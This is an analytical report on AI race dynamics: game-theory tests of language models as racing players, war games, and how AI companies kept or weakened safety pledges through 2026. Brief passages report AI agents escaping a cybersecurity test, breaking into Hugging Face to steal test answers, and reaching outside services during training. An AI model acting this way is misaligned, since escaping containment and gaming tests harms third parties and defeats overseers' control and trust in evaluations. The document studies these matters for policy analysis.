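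In these larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. With an executive described as willing to take risks, the order reversed, and it was unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect the order reversed because unsafe companies move into the lead, a problem that also affects the human data. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position.

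It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 per cent about expected payoffs. When the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 per cent, although the game had not changed. The larger models may understand the race much better, but the same test was not reported for them.

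*GT-HarmBench* covers a wider range of situations, each played only once. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment. Across 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the 15 models tested cooperated 47 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

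The models cooperated only a little more often in assurance games, 57 per cent of the time on average. GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in prisoner's dilemmas (59 per cent) than in assurance games (31 per cent), the opposite of what the payoffs favour. Offering the players a mediator improved results more than any other remedy tested. A government that asked a language model for advice about an arms race could get very different answers depending on the model.

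### War games with officials and experts

War games have more realistic players and problems, but they don't control the payoffs. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour into the game, which was set in 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China to slow its AI development. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

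The American team's choice shows that experienced people may try to hold a rival back as well as speed up their own work, an option that most of the formal models leave out. However, the greater danger of war was the moderator's decision. A moderator who expected China to negotiate could have given the same game a different outcome, so the game is not independent evidence of how China would react.

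RAND has run a larger series of exercises, called "Day After AGI". Rich Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 sessions over about a year, covering nine scenarios. The sessions lasted two hours each and totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten sessions about an AI-designed virus had 119 participants, drawn from senior government officials, analysts and subject experts.

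The scenario closest to an AI race is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report in the same series, describes the exercise. Players advised the US president in a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for government support.

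Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a large advantage also took more seriously the options that might destabilise relations with China.

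In RAND's formal model, these two quantities, the shared risk cost and the first-mover advantage, determine which game is being played. The exercise therefore supports the model's account of what matters to decision-makers. But the model simplifies by treating a country as a single player with one estimate of each quantity, whereas the participants disagreed even after the same briefing. Whether a government sees a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game may depend on which people are consulted and whose advice the president takes.

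The players also had trouble judging whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company had really built AGI. The company's claim alone was poor evidence, because a company that wants public money gains from being believed even if its claim is false. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and work out whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. The formal models mostly assume that players know these things.

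Time pressure pushed some players towards racing. Players who believed that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

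In Two Moonshots, RAND wrote China's decision into the scenario before play began, and nobody played a Chinese government that could accept an offer, reject it or cheat. The exercise therefore cannot show whether the players who wanted an understanding with China would have reached one. It also began with a race already under way, so it reveals more about how American advisers might respond to a race than about how one starts.

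## How AI companies kept their earlier commitments

Unlike volunteers in an experiment, AI companies have made past promises that others can check. Since 2018 they have promised to help a careful rival, to protect their models from thieves and to stop training if their safeguards fell behind. A company deciding whether to trust a rival's promise to slow down can look at whether these earlier promises were kept, although few of them would have slowed a company much in the race.

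### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

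A runner-up that kept this promise and joined the leader would end a race at its most dangerous point. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take the greatest risks when they know they are nearly level and would hate to see each other win. Joining the leader would remove both conditions.

OpenAI's promise doesn't require rivals to promise anything in return, but OpenAI decides which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are to success. It has never announced that a rival qualified, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has considered if any do.

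In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, omits the clause. In it, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commitment is much looser because it doesn't specify what would require OpenAI to act and doesn't promise to stop competing. Altman also promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but does not explain the omission. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had neither withdrawn the promise nor renewed it.

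### The 2023 call for a pause

On 22 March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose it if the labs could not arrange it quickly. None of the leading developers paused their training of such systems.

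Elon Musk signed the letter. He had incorporated a company called X.AI on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared, according to Nevada business records cited by Verdict. In June, he told a conference that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his view on record (Mollman, 2023). He launched the company publicly in July, well before the six-month pause would have ended (Fortune, 2023).

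Musk did not break a promise by founding an AI company. The letter he signed called for a pause that included everyone, and the pause covered training models more powerful than GPT-4, not founding companies. But his signature was cheap talk, meaning that it did not bind him, and he had started preparing to compete before he signed. In Charness's experiments, messages predicted behaviour much less well when people wrote them after choosing their moves.

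Critics rejected the pause for different reasons. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called it "sort of a collective action problem", and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said the research would happen in China if it did not happen in America. Both doubted that everyone would join. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, also thought a pause impractical, but he dismissed the debate about human extinction as an absurd use of time. Assurances that rivals would also pause might have persuaded people who shared Pichai's objection, but not those who saw no danger.

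### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. None of the commitments required a company to slow down or depended on what rivals did.

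In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, with wording taken from the companies' own promises. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

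The average company scored 53 per cent. The six highest scores belonged to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Average of the other ten | 41% |

Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent.

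Scores varied even more between types of promise:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Label or trace AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share information with governments | 13% |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The score for labelling is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically, but the eight that did still averaged 84 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

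A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. A company with a high score might have done the same things without promising to. Some of the terms were also very vague. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

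The results are therefore best read as a measure of what a rival could have verified from public documents. Even the most compliant company left a sixth of its promises unsupported by such documents. The gaps were largest where the work was costly or hidden, and slowing down training would be both.

### The Seoul commitments

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies told the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, lists no exception for what competitors do.

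The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. A company could fall short by missing a single component, but some had published nothing at all. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR, still showed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some of the six had joined after the summit where the promise was made.

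All five leading American developers had published frameworks by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had signed the Seoul commitments but still had no framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed them.

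Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to tell whether the company would follow it. Each company sets its own thresholds, which the reviewers found were rarely numerical. xAI's framework allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks a test has revealed. The index lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but that listing is based on the company's own survey answer.

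No signatory is known to have faced a risk that it had called intolerable and that its safeguards could not contain. The promise to stop is therefore untested, so two years without a known breach are weak evidence that companies would keep it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a similar pledge on its own in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The pledge did not depend on what other developers did.

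Anthropic loosened parts of the policy three times before it changed the pledge. In October 2024 it raised the maximum time between full assessments of a model from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Two months later it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes and did not mention competitors.

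The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the unilateral pledge. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

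The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It has replaced the old pledge with three promises that depend on competitors. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
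|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
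| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises fit an assurance game. Anthropic would hold back when it is safely ahead or when everyone else is careful. But it sets a high standard of proof for its rivals' behaviour, and a single careless competitor releases it from the second promise. If that competitor is also close behind, the first promise lapses too. The policy therefore contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, the most dangerous situation in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

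The new version also requires Anthropic to publish more. Anthropic must release a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing. About once a year, it must commission an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. A rival would learn more about Anthropic's safety work than before, but have less assurance that Anthropic would stop.

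### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind do if rivals are less careful

OpenAI had added a clause about competitors ten months earlier, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI presents this as a response to changes in "the frontier landscape". Before making any adjustment, it would have to:

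- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- announce publicly that it was adjusting its requirements;
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's.

Because OpenAI must announce any use of the clause, outsiders should learn of it. The third condition gives the company more discretion, because if a rival has already released a dangerous system, OpenAI can argue that a second one adds little to the overall risk. This is the case in the earlier extension of RAND's model where the second racer adds no danger, and racing is always the better reply to a racing rival.

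The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but that limit depends on how weak its rivals' safeguards are. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100 and OpenAI required 80. If a rival released a similar system with safeguards of 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective. A third company with the same rule could then drop to 42. The safest of the three would score only two points higher than the least safe.

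Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared, and that the same update also ended mandatory tests of whether models could spread disinformation.

According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. One judged that it had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it last updated in April 2026. The reviewer found that all the developers' policies include the condition that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Meta had also backed away from its pause commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* gives a reason, reporting that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

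The institute has a stake in this debate. It organised the 2023 letter, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The low grades the reviewers gave partly reflect those views. Their finding that companies weakened their pledges depends less on opinion, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents support it for those two companies.

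### Limits that companies kept at a cost

In early 2026, Anthropic gave up a contract with the US Department of Defense rather than drop its demand for explicit bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that strike without human oversight. The Trump administration responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk". Hours after Anthropic refused, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had voiced support for Anthropic's position earlier that week.

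Anthropic's refusal to sign the contract is the clearest case of a frontier developer keeping to a stated limit when it was expensive to do so. It was a costly signal in Kydd's sense, since a company that cared only about revenue and official favour would have signed. It showed that Anthropic would accept a loss to control how customers used its models, but not that it would accept a slower pace of research, because it could refuse the contract and keep training at full speed.

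The case also shows that a company may know little about whether others respect its limits. According to the *AI Safety Index*, Amodei was later asked about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

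Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and in June 2026 publicly released a successor with more safeguards. As with any delayed release, the company could keep using the model for its own research, so a rival would learn little from the restriction about whether Anthropic would also stop training.

### Why companies weakened their promises

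The companies' policy changes have two main explanations. Several of the institute's reviewers think competition weakened the promises. One judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". On this view, each company that makes its promises conditional gives the others a reason to do the same. The companies say that a pledge to pause makes sense only if rivals match it, and that they replaced pledges that might have done harm with ones they could keep.

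Game theory partly supports the companies. Even a trustworthy player in an assurance game would refuse to promise restraint unconditionally, because holding back alone leaves it worse off and, in RAND's model, prevents none of the danger. A conditional promise can also be more credible, because the company would want to keep it once the condition was met. No company is known to have secretly broken its pledge to pause. Anthropic changed its policy openly, before the pledge had required it to stop.

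Anthropic already had powerful rivals when it made its pledge in 2023, so competition was not new in 2026. By then, those rivals had moved closer to its position, at least on paper. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also pledged to pause at one time, and the Seoul signatories had all promised not to build models they could not make safe. These similar written promises did not create enough trust to keep the pledges in place, perhaps because the companies did not believe one another or because they worried about developers such as DeepSeek that had promised nothing.

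A unilateral slowdown can be useful. In the models by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and by Gan, rivals slow down somewhat when one company does. Anthropic's argument is stronger if its rivals are much less careful, a difference Gan's model leaves out.

The evidence cannot settle which explanation is right, partly because there are so few cases. Four companies weakened their pledges, but they watch and copy one another, so these are not four independent observations. An unconditional pledge is also something that a company would want to drop whether it was willing to slow down alongside others or intended to race regardless. The two kinds of company would behave differently only if rivals proved that they were being careful, and by June 2026 no company had said that its rivals had done so. The Future of Life Institute noted in July that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing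 or pausing development, and that the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But all three made this conditional on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on verifiable terms, and none committed to going first. So when executives again called for a slower pace in September, there was no earlier example of how their companies would act once rivals met such terms.

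The procedure for changing a promise may matter more to a rival deciding whether to slow down than the motive for changing it. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the policy after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, and Anthropic has to publish it only "prior to or on its effective date". It issued three more versions in April and May 2026. A competitor that had slowed down because of the policy could find out that a promise had been dropped only on the day it stopped applying. Requiring several months' notice would give that competitor time to respond, much as faster detection of cheating does in the repeated games.

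## The 2026 pledges to slow down and what followed

Early in 2026, executives discussed slowing down only as a hypothetical. Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and Amodei said he would favour a slowdown if someone could verify that everyone was complying. Amodei also wrote in January that stopping or substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. Neither man promised to act, and their conditions depended on many others agreeing, so the remarks did not require their companies to change anything.

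On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It also disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test. Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the agents reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare.

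### The employees' statement

A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

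More than 1,200 people signed within two days. They included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Altman, Musk and Hassabis did not sign, though Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count of how many people at each company had signed by the first evening:

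| Company | Share of staff who signed | Employees listed on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10% | about 5,600 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3% | about 10,500 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 2% | about 10,200 | 199 |

The shares are rough, partly because some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind and many of the employees on LinkedIn don't work in research. Mowshowitz points out that senior staff signed at a much higher rate than these averages suggest, and that Musk's company was conspicuously absent.

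Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, but OpenAI was vaguer about timing. It said that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

Seventy of the first signatories added comments, and their views differed widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government stepped in, according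 to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Several comments describe an assurance game. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote in Pacing the Frontier that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the companies can see that the others want to slow down too. If that is right, a public list of names is useful in itself because it reduces each company's doubt about the others, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would change nothing. But few of the people on the list decide how fast their companies go, and employees may be more willing than their boards to give up first place.

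Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, thought the statement was too soft. Mowshowitz replied that it was deliberately vague, which allowed people with very different views of the danger to sign.

### Amodei's September essay

Pressure on the companies rose again in early September. On the 4th, state legislators who had written AI safety laws asked all frontier developers in a letter to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Two days later, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, three days earlier.

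Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, then resigned. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger but said the company was trying its best.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models, he argued, so an extra year or two would now be valuable.

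Amodei gave two reasons for acting immediately. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. He said this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. In his view, a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every developer to act as though the incident had been its own.

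The plan had three steps, but Anthropic committed to only one of them without waiting for others. It would give a permanent place inside the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. Limits on speed would require agreements among companies and then among governments. Evaluators may be able to tell the world how fast a company is moving, but their presence does not slow it down. Amodei therefore did not promise, on the day he called for a slower pace, that Anthropic would slow down alone.

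### What the other executives promised

Three rivals replied within nine hours, as Berkowitz recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

| Executive | Reply on 12 September | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to pace the frontier | To admit embedded evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work | None |

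Altman and Amodei both committed to giving outsiders access. Berkowitz describes the executives as having vowed to limit themselves, which goes further than what they said. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* makes the narrower point that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

Altman later explained that by pacing he meant progress that would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. By this definition, a company is pacing whenever it spends time or computing power on safety that it could have spent on capabilities, which every frontier developer already does to some extent. Altman gave no figure for how much slower OpenAI would go.

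He also said that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law. But nine days after the essay, OpenAI was still planning to automate research. The first goal in its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself. OpenAI might see such a system as the best hope of making AI safe, but if the system worked, it would also speed up the process that had alarmed Amodei.

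### OpenAI's pauses and its delayed share offering

OpenAI did stop some of its work. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch reporting, links the September pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an AI agent got into a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies held themselves to comparable standards.

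OpenAI's 11-day stop is weak evidence of how it would behave in a general slowdown, although the stop was expensive given its computing bills and was more than any rival had announced by then. Even a company determined to win the race might have stopped to repair its defences if its models kept escaping, since another break-in could bring lawsuits, lost customers and government intervention. OpenAI resumed training once it had improved its containment.

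In an interview with Fortune the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman had also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Private ownership may protect a company from shareholders who want faster growth, but it also lets the company disclose less. Delaying the offering was a financial sacrifice, but it did not limit the speed of research, and OpenAI could still raise money from private investors to train its next model.

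### New models and faster progress

The companies kept announcing striking results after September. On 6 October, five days after its pause ended, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models in November.

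These releases do not prove that the executives broke their word, because companies often finish training a model months before releasing it. OpenAI, for example, had already announced in early September that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Even if every company had slowed down sharply on 12 September, new models would probably have kept appearing throughout the autumn.

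METR, which now has staff embedded at Anthropic, had better evidence. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published version, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. Because the estimate describes October, it is better evidence of the acceleration that worried Amodei than of any response to his essay.

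On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress set out in its safety policy. It based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The announcement did not by itself mean that Anthropic would slow down. In the February version of the policy, Anthropic promised to delay such powerful models only if it was clearly ahead of its competitors or all of them were careful.

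OpenAI then published evidence of its own. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reported the company's internal scores for *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI reports them on a logarithmic scale:

| Model or stage | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
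| The model that began to produce major mathematical results | about 0.76 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 |

The scores improved much faster in 2026 than before. Pachocki attributed this mainly to earlier investments in research and computing power, with a smaller contribution from automated research. If he is right, some of the progress in late 2026 resulted from decisions OpenAI made long before anyone promised to slow down. He also warned that AI could bring a rush of new training methods as soon as 2027.

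### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered in November

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of AI. He also described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily, which for the first time included a delay in training.

| Anthropic's action | Limits |
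|---|---|
| It put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | Work on existing models can continue |
| It paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better | Anthropic can still use new models internally |
| It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones | Safety research is exempt, and older models can still do the work |
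| It moved more than 100 technical staff to safety, security and alignment | Anthropic can move them back |

Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no specific incident prompted the delay and that the hundred staff involved came from teams working on the frontier. They make up about 2 per cent of the Anthropic employees counted on LinkedIn in July, but presumably a much larger share of those who train its models. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

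Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is using the time to set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. Anthropic would have reason to do this even if it cared only about winning, since a thief could hand its best model to a competitor.

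The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is tiny. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI will pass beyond human control after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would then gain humanity 84 days. The gain could be smaller, because Anthropic could keep making progress with its older models during the waits. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do.

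Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long. The difference suggests how long Anthropic is prepared to wait alone and how much longer it will wait only if its rivals do too. A company in an assurance game would behave this way, but so would one in a prisoner's dilemma that could choose how much to slow down, since it too would gain from a rule that bound everyone.

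Amodei still opposes a full pause. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz, in a response to the essay, notes that only the first reason would disappear if everyone stopped together. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If Amodei's answer is no, his preferences about a full pause are closer to deadlock than to an assurance game, even if he sincerely wants a slower pace.

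OpenAI published its latest position, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities, but also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Under their proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before their models crossed an agreed level of capability. InfoCom notes that they left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI did not announce a unilateral limit in the meantime.

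### Did anyone slow down?

By early December, the clearest evidence of a slowdown was two pauses by OpenAI and a delay by Anthropic, all reported by the companies themselves. Neither Musk's company nor Google had announced anything comparable.

The overall pace is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the pledges. Suppose a company was about to double its rate of progress but limited the increase to 50 per cent. Outsiders would see it speeding up, although it was moving a quarter more slowly than it could have. Another company might slow down only because it ran short of chips or good ideas. Altman's definition, slower than AI development "otherwise could be", is compatible with almost any speed outsiders might measure.

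Anthropic's six-week delay presents the same difficulty, because it is meaningful only if the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November. Large training runs often slip for ordinary reasons, such as late hardware or faulty code, and a company could describe such a delay as a sacrifice. There is no evidence that Anthropic did so, but a rival deciding whether to trust it would want someone independent to have seen the original schedule.

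Embedded evaluators could provide that evidence if a company let them see its plans before each training run and compare those plans with what happened. They could also record how much of its computing power went to capability research, the quantity companies choose in Gan's model. A sustained drop in that share would be much better evidence of pacing than a late product launch, because the record would cover models the public had never seen.

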